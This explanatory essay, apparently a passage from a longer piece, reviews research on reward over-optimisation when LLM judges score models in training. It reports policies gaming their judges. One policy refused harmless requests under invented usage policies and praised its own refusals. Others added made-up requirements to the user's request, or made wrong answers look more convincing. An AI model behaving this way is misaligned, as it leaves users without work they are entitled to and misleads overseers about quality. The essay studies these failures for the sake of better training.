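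These scores are right only if the judge applies the criteria correctly. A program can count the words, and a comment outside the story is easy to spot. Deciding whether the ending changes what came before requires understanding the whole story, and the evidence on surprise suggests that judges may be poor at this. If the judge gets this wrong for Draft B, B's score falls to 3/7, level with Draft C, and that one error makes training discourage the best story.

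## Does a more careful judge withstand training?

Both judged rewards and criteria rewards go wrong when the judge misjudges a draft. A judge can do very well on an accuracy test and still ruin a training run, which limits the obvious remedy of using a better judge, such as a larger model, one trained on more preferences, or one that reasons before scoring.

### How a nearly perfect judge can pick junk

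Suppose one draft in 1,000 is junk, such as a page of self-praise with no story, and the judge gives junk its highest score. If it scores everything else perfectly, it is right about 99.9% of drafts. Now let the policy write 1,000 drafts and keep the judge's favourite. The chance that at least one of them is junk is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

and whenever there is one, the judge picks it. So a judge with 99.9% accuracy selects junk 63% of the time. With 8 drafts to choose from, the figure would be only 0.8%, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%.

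Training has a similar effect, but more gradually. If one draft in a group of eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. Junk drafts are rare at first, but training reinforces each one this strongly. If their share doubled every 50 steps, it would grow from 0.1% to about half of all drafts in 450 steps.

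Researchers call it *reward over-optimisation* when a policy is optimised for a reward so heavily that true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

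They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed one curve when they picked the best of $n$ drafts and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

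Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce them. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ would double both the height of the peak and the distance to it, but the curve would still peak. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting policy did no more than stopping training earlier would.

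Gao and colleagues also explain why random noise can't account for the fall. If the judge's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, higher-scoring drafts are still better on average, but by less than the scores suggest. When noise and quality vary equally, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. A decline in quality therefore points to another kind of error, such as a blind spot.

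More data improves matters slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement $\Delta$ in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible responses, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. Even if $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit only about 1.4 times.

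In the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge, the best achievable reward closely followed the predicted curve over that range, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some settings. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so no policy could develop new ways to fool a judge.

### Errors among the best drafts

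Accuracy also misleads because it counts every mistake equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why mistakes about the highest-scoring drafts matter most. When training maximises the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the ideal result is a policy that multiplies each draft's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 1. (This $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the coefficient in the curves above.)

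Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A draft with the top score then gains about 22,000 times as much weight as one with the bottom score. After training, drafts from the top tenth of the scale make up 63% of the output and those from the bottom half make up less than 1%, so the judge's scores for poor drafts hardly matter.

Two judges can be equally accurate and still lead training to different results. For example, one might rank the better half of all drafts correctly but reverse the order of the worse half, while the other ranks the worse half correctly but reverses the better half. On random pairs, each is wrong only when both drafts come from the half it reverses, so both are 75% accurate. But under heavy optimisation, the first leads the policy to the best possible draft and the second leads it to an average one.

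Zhang and colleagues found that real judging is also weaker among high-quality responses. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, grade responses with them. The rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The lower figure probably reflects many good responses earning the same score. They counted ties as errors, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing.

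They then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent responses and add criteria that separated them. Agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to between 48% and 49%. On medical prompts, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. In longer runs, the win rate peaked early and fell rapidly with the original rubrics, while the best refined rubrics delayed the fall until late in training. GPT-4.1 also picked the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences.

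These results fit the earlier evidence that judges do worse on writing from capable models.

### Testing judges that reason

A judge that reasons before scoring might notice things that a quick verdict misses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this at Meta and Yale:

1. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model. It scored about 164,000 responses to general requests from 0 to 9.
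2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some gave only a score. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then practised by reinforcement learning with a reward for scores close to its own.
3. Each judge supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The main policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.
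4. The reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Every judge had instructions to mark down responses designed to win a high score, because preliminary runs had already produced some.

The judges that gave only a score failed at every size. Most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. The researchers also tried penalizing policies for drifting from the starting model, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented the hacking.

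Adding rubrics didn't stop the policy from learning to exploit the judge either, though it did raise the judge's agreement with the reference judge. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used it both when learning to score and when training the policy.

Here is how agreement before training compares with what happened afterwards. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

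| Judge | Agreement | Hacking visible to the reference judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | No |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a much smaller one with lower agreement seemed to succeed. Policies trained with the last two judges kept improving according to the reference judge. The gains were slow until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then became much faster.

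Reasoning alone was not enough for a judge to withstand training. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained in the same way led to a milder version of the usual decline. A version of the 8-billion-parameter judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning instead of 982 led to more severe hacking by the policies trained with it. An ordinary Qwen3-4B model, which reasoned but had not been trained on the reference judge's scores, produced little improvement.

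### High scores for refusing to write

When Liu and colleagues read the responses behind the high scores, they found that the Llama policy had stopped doing the tasks. It refused harmless requests, cited a usage policy it had invented to forbid each one, and then declared the refusal correct. They inspected more than 100 responses and found the same strategy in all of them. When one user asked for a short essay on personal habits, the reference judge accepted the invented rule, found nothing designed to mislead it, and gave the refusal a 9.

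The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, including with warnings about this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. A judge from outside the experiment also failed. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical requests, and the two Qwen policies did not reach the same level.

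Having the judge compare drafts was no protection. In a smaller experiment, a reasoning judge compared each draft with all the others in its group, which made training take about six times as long. The resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. It praised its own responses, added invented requirements to the user's request, and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own and prefer the response that satisfied them.

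The lighthouse prompt shows that an otherwise excellent judge may help little. Suppose the judge scores the original three drafts correctly, at 5, 8 and 4, but gives a 9 to a Draft D, which declines to write the story and cites a rule against fiction about lighthouses. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 2.06, so the advantages are −0.73 for A, +0.73 for B, −1.21 for C and +1.21 for D. Training reinforces the refusal most, even though the judge gives the self-praising Draft C the lowest score and correctly rates Draft B the best of the stories.

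Liu and colleagues conclude that a small judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to train a policy that the reference judge rates highly. A less flattering explanation is that a judge that copies another's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so any trick that works on the small judge is likely to work on the reference judge too. The other judges had different weaknesses, which the reference judge could detect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case, training with the better judges did not make the Llama policy's answers better for users.

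So better judges can delay the failure, as the larger score-only judges did, or hide it. Hidden failure is arguably worse for the designer, who would know to stop the run if the reference judge's scores fell. When both judges' scores rise, the run looks successful, and only someone who reads the responses will notice the problem.

Stopping early might still have limited the damage. DeepSeek trained with its reward models for 400 steps, and a run of that length would have ended well before the sharp rise in this experiment. But the timing depends on the policy and the judge, so 400 steps is not a safe limit in general.

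This is one experiment, with general requests and judges trained to imitate a single model. It doesn't show that every reward based on a judge ends this way, and in the study that trained a judge on screenwriters' choices, people did prefer the resulting stories. The experiment also doesn't show whether the newest judges of 2026 would accept an invented rule.

### What agreement between judges leaves out

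Agreement between two judges is weak evidence of quality, because they may agree on ordinary responses but differ on junk, or both accept the same junk. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed. The policy had begun to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens, often just a phrase introducing a solution, and its judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted them as correct.

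This judge's task was easier than judging fiction because it could compare each response with a reference answer. Even so, many models made the same mistake. On one set of general questions, the phrase "Thought process:" with nothing after it passed 67% of the time with the Qwen judge and 29% with GPT-4o, but only 0.5% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones, and neither written reasoning nor a majority vote reliably prevented the mistake.

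Zhao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on an existing judge's training data, plus 20,000 opening sentences with no substance, labelled as wrong. Both judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect agreement. But on a set of open-domain questions, the existing judge accepted a single blank space as a correct answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the new one. The agreement test could not reveal this difference because it used ordinary responses, and competent models don't normally answer with a blank space.

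The extra training data also helped with junk that wasn't in it, so designers can make a judge more robust if they know roughly what kind of junk to show it. A blank space is much easier to label as wrong than a polite refusal with a plausible reason.

### Predicting which judge will work

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes the link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance as poorly understood. For example, *R-Align* (2026) trained copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two judges that had similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

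Part of the problem is that benchmarks use different prompts from those in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested how well accuracy predicts which reward model will train the better policy. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts was a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark, which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, predicts results after selection and training better than other benchmarks do. Both findings suggest testing a judge on the kind of work it will score.

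Even then, accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same judges throughout but varied how the judges were asked for verdicts. They trained policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models.

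In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they led to fewer ties. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a less accurate reward can do better if it separates the drafts more. Ratings were also more stable when the researchers repeated the question or changed how strict the judge should be.

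Ties don't fully explain the results, though. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 settings, even though it didn't consistently reduce ties. Asking about all the criteria at once reduced accuracy and usually increased ties, but the policies were worse in only 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Most differences between policies were small. So fewer ties and more stable verdicts are promising signs, but neither reliably predicts a better policy.

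Measuring ties would not have revealed the invented refusals either. It can show that the policy has something to learn from without showing that it is the right thing. A judge that gives every refusal a 9 and every honest attempt a 5 never ties the two, yet it rewards the policy for refusing.

There is some evidence that a judge's ordinary accuracy predicts how well it withstands training. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of robots trained with it in simulation. But the simulator can check whether the robot has completed its task, so the reward model can learn from true labels, and a robot arm has fewer ways than a writer to get an undeserved high score. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal errors on unseen comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, even when they differ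 in size and training data. However, their reward models all learned from the same reference judge, which makes them more alike than the judges a designer usually chooses between.

Judges also did well when Zhang and colleagues used them to select responses from an unchanged policy. The average gain over a single response grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40, with no sign of the decline that over-optimisation would cause. But choosing among 40 candidates is a mild test. If one draft in 1,000 were junk, only 4% of sets of 40 would contain any, and junk wouldn't become more common because the policy doesn't change.

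A more direct approach is to test the judge with junk. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an audit that does this before training on questions with definite answers. It measures how often the judge accepts various kinds of worthless response, under the exact settings it will use in training. How often the policy produces each kind also matters, because training can't reinforce a response that the policy never produces. If a policy writes a certain kind of junk 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, one response in 250 receives a false reward, which may be enough for training to reinforce that junk. Such an audit could have caught the blank spaces and empty openings, but it would have caught the invented refusals only if someone had thought to include them.

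## Can a system learn from its own verdicts?

A developer training its most capable model may have no stronger model to use as a judge, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Self-judging avoids both problems because the model being trained, or a copy of it, supplies the reward. One objection is that self-judging can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Defenders reply that a model may be able to recognise good work that it rarely produces.

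### Why judging may be easier than writing

If a model writes one excellent story in ten and can pick it out, training can make such stories more common. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, call this difference in ability the generation-verification gap. They define it as the average quality of the draft a model picks from several of its own, minus the average quality of a single draft. When the model picks from two drafts, the gap is the average over pairs of

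$$|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $|\Delta|$ is the difference in quality between the drafts and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one.

Lighthouse drafts A, B and C have true qualities of 5, 8 and 4. Choosing at random between two of them gives an average quality of 5.67 across all pairs. A judge that always picks the better draft raises this by 1.33 points, to 7, and one that is right 68% of the time on every pair raises it by 0.48. A judge that ranks B above A but prefers the self-praising Draft C to both does worse than random choice, by 0.33 points.

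The gap is therefore zero if the drafts are equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse draft. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small enough training step improves average quality whenever the gap is positive. The proof covers one idealised step. After that step, the policy writes different drafts, so the gap may have changed.

They also looked for the gap in fiction. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared their own stories in pairs and chose the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single drafts more than half the time. Its preference was stronger when the models had more drafts to choose from, and stronger for the larger model's choices.

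### From self-rewarding models to a changing rubric

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. One model writes several responses to an instruction, scores them, and trains on pairs of a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response. The updated model then repeats the process, so its judging may improve along with its writing. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method worked for following instructions but did poorly in mathematics.

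The proposed remedy was to have the model judge individual steps instead of whole solutions, and compare them instead of scoring them. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution, compares every pair and continues from the best. It then trains on the best and worst candidates. Over three rounds, a 72-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, while the original method's average fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. But about four fifths of the gain came from roughly eight problems in two small competition tests. The model had also learned to judge from about 4,200 examples with explanations by OpenAI's o1, so it did not start from its own verdicts alone.

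Motwani and colleagues also use comparisons, but they change the standard of comparison during training:

1. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on a single criterion, which at first is how well the story meets the prompt. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.
3. After 100 steps, the program adds a second criterion, a coherent plot. The judge compares the stories on each criterion separately.
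4. The program adds another criterion every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest always counts for half the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

The fifth criterion, "show, don't tell", is added at step 400 with a weight of 1/2, and the four earlier ones then have 1/8 each. Originality is added last, at step 1,200. By then the judge makes 364 comparisons per prompt, if it compares each of the 28 pairs once per criterion.

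The researchers chose the interval after training separate models on one criterion each. Over 200 steps, each model's stories kept improving on its criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Even a sensible criterion such as plot coherence can make stories worse if it is the only reward for long enough. Adding another criterion before this happens gives the policy less time to exploit any single one.

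This method still requires human help. The researchers had to specify by hand the 13 criteria for what counts as good, which the model uses to reach its verdicts.

### Who preferred the stories

*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that the trained model's writing won 70.5% of comparisons with the base model's. The judges, whom the conference abstract does not identify, were three professional annotators, all native English speakers with creative writing experience. Each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. A statistical check found no sign that they favoured longer stories.

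This is good evidence that self-judging can improve fiction, but the annotators compared the finished model only with the untrained one. The evidence that the model kept improving past 1,000 steps comes from GPT-5.2, which preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's about 75% of the time by step 1,300. A model trained on scores from a fixed rubric levelled off between 55% and 65%. GPT-5.2's final judgments were close to the annotators', which is some reason to trust its earlier ones. But on another writing test, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model only 59.2% of the time, and the average score it gave the stories fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

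Further runs show which part of the method mattered most. The figures are GPT-5.2's preferences for each trained model over the base model:

| Reward | Fixed rubric | Changing rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores each story alone | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing the stories. The changing rubric added about four points, a small gain for a test that draws only 20 prompts at a time. Three random orders of the criteria did as well as the planned order or better, at 73.9% to 81.0%, so a designer need not worry much about their order.

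The changing rubric mattered more for medical advice. Scores with a changing rubric improved the HealthBench result by 13.4%, compared with 8.3% with a fixed rubric and 14.6% for the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check, so a judge can score them reliably without a comparison.

### Does the judge favour its own writing?

A model might also prefer its own writing to anyone else's. Choosing it often doesn't prove bias, because the writing may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the share of comparisons in which a model chooses its own response and subtracts the share in which a panel of three other models chooses that model's response.

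On general requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, chose its own answers over those of a much larger Llama model 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did. For the version with 14 billion parameters, the gap was only 2.1 points. But a large gap can come from incompetence rather than self-preference. If the panel prefers a weak model's answers in 5% of comparisons, and the weak model guesses at random, it will choose its own answers half the time, which produces a gap of 45 points.

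Familiar style accounts for part of the preference. When another model rewrote both responses in the same style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs, so an excess of a point or two means little.

Self-preference may do less harm in training than in contests between models. All the drafts in a GRPO group come from the policy, so an equal bonus for each one cancels out. The bonus does not cancel out if it is larger for drafts that are more typical of the model. A judge that favors its usual style may score a striking story like Draft B lower because it is unfamiliar.

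### When training makes errors more convincing

The strongest evidence against self-judging comes from tasks with an answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write four answers to each school mathematics problem in a set. The model judged its answers without seeing the key, then trained on pairs made up of one answer it had accepted and one it had rejected. Zhou used the key only to check the results. Over two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%.

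A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge passes (the true-positive rate) and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes (the false-positive rate). The pass rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $t$ was 0.964 and $f$ was 0.651, so

$$p = 0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$$

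Nearly three quarters of the answers that passed were already wrong. Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's accuracy:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

The gap can't exceed $1-a$, which was 0.791 at the start, because no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. Training brought the gap close to that limit, ending at 0.735.

Almost all the growth came from $f$, which reached 0.906 in one run while $t$ barely changed. The difference $t - f$, which equals $J$ for pass-or-fail scores, fell from 0.313 to 0.059, so the judge could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. A frozen copy of the original judge also passed many more wrong answers after training. The policy's mistakes had therefore become more convincing, and freezing the judge, as Motwani and colleagues did, would not have prevented this.

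To test whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy no longer widened, which confirms that training on the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. But even with a perfect reward, accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. So accuracy stayed flat under self-judging partly because such short training could teach little.

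The study also calls for caution because it has a single author, who trained policies with at most 14 billion parameters and suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time and the gap after training was only 0.086. In a repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two. The danger seems greatest when the policy is usually wrong, because training then has more mistakes to make convincing.

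Zhou's results with programs are also less encouraging than those of Motwani and colleagues with stories. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model picked the best of 16 attempts at a programming task, the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. In the fiction experiment, another language model judged the choices, and its preferences may have overlapped with the smaller model's. But a programming error can also be harder to spot than a dull story, and the annotators' verdict suggests the gains in fiction were real.

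### Why a panel of judges still failed

If one judge is easy to fool, a designer might require several to agree. Zhou tried this with judges from three model families, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three passed it. After training against the Qwen model's own verdicts, the judges passed these shares of the wrong answers in one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 90.6% |
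| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.8% |
| All three together | 55.2% |

If the judges had made their mistakes independently, they would still have unanimously accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918), because each judge accepted so many on its own. Shared mistakes account for the other eight percentage points and made the panel barely stricter than Llama alone. The average over three runs was worse, at 65%.

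Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training made the wrong answers more plausible, so every judge passed more of them, even Llama and Gemma, which had not supplied any reward. If this is right, taking a majority vote or an average would not help either. Zhou proves that any rule for combining verdicts has the same weakness if an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer and every judge's verdict depends on plausibility.

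Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Policies that learned to refuse harmless requests also fooled judges they had not trained against, so the problem is not limited to mathematics. A panel helps only to the extent that some member rejects bad work that the others accept.

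### Committing to an answer first

When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, the judge still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before using the policy's, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

Both figures come from a sample of 128 questions, so 0.012 represents roughly one wrong answer. A larger test supports the result. The same judge solved all 1,319 test questions without seeing the policy's answers, and accepting only the policy's answers that matched the judge's let through about 1% of the wrong ones and 97% of the correct ones.

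Having the judge commit to its own answer first works because a persuasive explanation can no longer change that answer. A wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%.

However, the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved only 20%. In effect, the judge wrote a fairly good answer key and the program compared answers with it, which is close to a rule reward. A judge that can't solve the problem gains nothing from committing to an answer first. On the programming tasks, committing first slightly increased how much the 1.7-billion-parameter judge overstated the success of the programs it chose, from 0.588 to 0.637, though it reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 0.378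 to 0.227. Committing first therefore helps least when a model is working at the limit of its ability, which is when a developer is most likely to need self-judging.

Committing first also prevented false rewards during training, as the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same.

### What could a judge of stories commit to?

If a judge writes its own lighthouse story before reading the drafts, even the best draft won't match it. Zhou's remedy requires a final answer that a program can match, and he leaves open-ended work to future research.

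The failure may also be milder in fiction than in mathematics, because a story that careful readers think is good usually is good, while a wrong sum is wrong however convincing it looks. The remaining danger is that the story impresses the model but not the readers. Advice and research ideas are closer to mathematics, because they can sound right and still be wrong.

Designers have several possible substitutes for a committed answer:

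| Substitute | What it fixes in advance | Evidence in open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written before the draft is seen | The standards | Tested in self-judged training with criteria from people; criteria from the judge tested mainly for accuracy |
| A reference piece | An example of good work | Used in training, but apparently not tested as a defence against persuasive bad work |
| Comparison instead of scoring | Nothing | Tested in self-judged training on fiction |
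| A hidden set of human ratings | An outside check | Apparently untested during self-judged training on fiction |

For open-ended work, writing criteria before reading the responses is the closest a judge can come to committing to an answer in advance. In a procedure from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge uses only the prompt to write four to seven questions that it can check separately, then applies them to two responses. Self-praise at the end of a response therefore can't lead the judge to add a criterion that favours it.

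But the judge may choose poor criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested this with two 8-billion-parameter judges on pairs in which the worse response was the more polished. Each judge used rubrics written by the model it was built from. GPT-5 rated these rubrics, and the researchers compared the judges' accuracy with good, bad and randomly chosen ones:

| Rubric | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
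|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

On average, self-written rubrics did not improve the verdicts, because good rubrics helped a lot but bad ones hurt about as much. The figures for good rubrics may be optimistic, since GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred response from the rejected one, information that a model writing criteria in advance doesn't have.

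Training can make self-written rubrics more useful. Kawabata and Sugawara taught one copy of the model to write helpful rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. Average accuracy on four tests was 58.3% for Tulu, up from 55.0% for judges that used no rubric, and 78.5% for Qwen, up from 74.7%. But this training used pairs with known preferences, so the system was not learning only from its own verdicts.

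Other research favours human help too. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models tend to write generic criteria, which help judges less than criteria people write for the particular request. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to refine model-written rubrics by checking how they score example responses, but still recommends that experts review them.

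Even a good rubric leaves the judge more freedom than a committed answer does. A program can check whether two numbers match, but the judge still has to decide whether an ending "changes what came before", and the draft may influence that decision. A designer also cannot assume that the verdict depends closely on what the draft says. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) could partly predict judges' verdicts from the rubric alone. When they reversed a response or a criterion, the verdicts often did not change accordingly.

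A reference piece gives the judge something more concrete to compare drafts with. Motwani and colleagues describe a related method, Compute as Teacher, that combines several of a model's drafts into a reference answer, turns that answer into a rubric and rewards new drafts for meeting its criteria. This suits medical questions, where good answers have much in common. For fiction, the judge's own story could become a template. If that story is conventional, the judge may prefer Draft A to Draft B only because Draft A is more like it.

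Comparison has the best direct evidence, since it accounts for most of the improvement in the fiction experiment. But it doesn't hold the judge to any standard, so a judge that favors self-praise will still prefer Draft C.

Hidden human ratings would serve the same purpose as Zhou's answer key. During training, readers would compare some of the policy's drafts, and the designer would check whether the judge still agreed with the readers, without using their choices as a reward. The drafts would have to be recent because the policy's writing changes as it trains. The check need not be large. If Motwani and colleagues had spread their 500 human-judged pairs over five points in training, each win rate would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is too wide to detect a slow decline, but narrow enough to detect a collapse like the one in Zhou's experiment.

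## Do gains on written criteria mean better work?

A rubric for the lighthouse story can cover the word limit and the ending, but not everything that makes a story worth reading. Training raises the score on the listed criteria, while the rest of the story may improve, stay the same or get worse. Economists studied the same problem in employees' pay long before it came up in training language models.

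### Paying for part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose an editor can count how many required points a story covers but can't measure how imaginative it is. The story's value is the hours spent on coverage multiplied by the hours spent on imagination. For a fixed wage, the writer is content to work ten hours and divide them as the editor asks, so five hours on each gives a value of 25. If the editor then adds a bonus for coverage, the writer works twelve hours but spends them all on coverage, because imagination earns nothing extra, and the story's value falls to zero.

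Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in cases like this the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even though one part of the job is easy to measure. When the two kinds of work compete less completely, some bonus is worthwhile. If the measured work can be measured exactly, their result simplifies to

$$\text{best bonus} = B_m - s\,B_u$$

where $B_m$ and $B_u$ are the values of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, and $s$ is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If both kinds are worth 1 per hour, the best bonus is 0 when $s$ is 1, and 0.5 when $s$ is 0.5. If the measured work makes the rest easier, $s$ is negative and the best bonus is greater than 1.

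A policy doesn't get tired, but readers have limited patience, so material added to meet one criterion can make them miss something better. The designer can't copy the fixed wage either, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every draft gets the same reward. Whether rubrics help therefore depends largely on whether meeting the criteria improves or weakens the work's other qualities, which only experiments can settle.

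### Credit for criteria that the policy has not met

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

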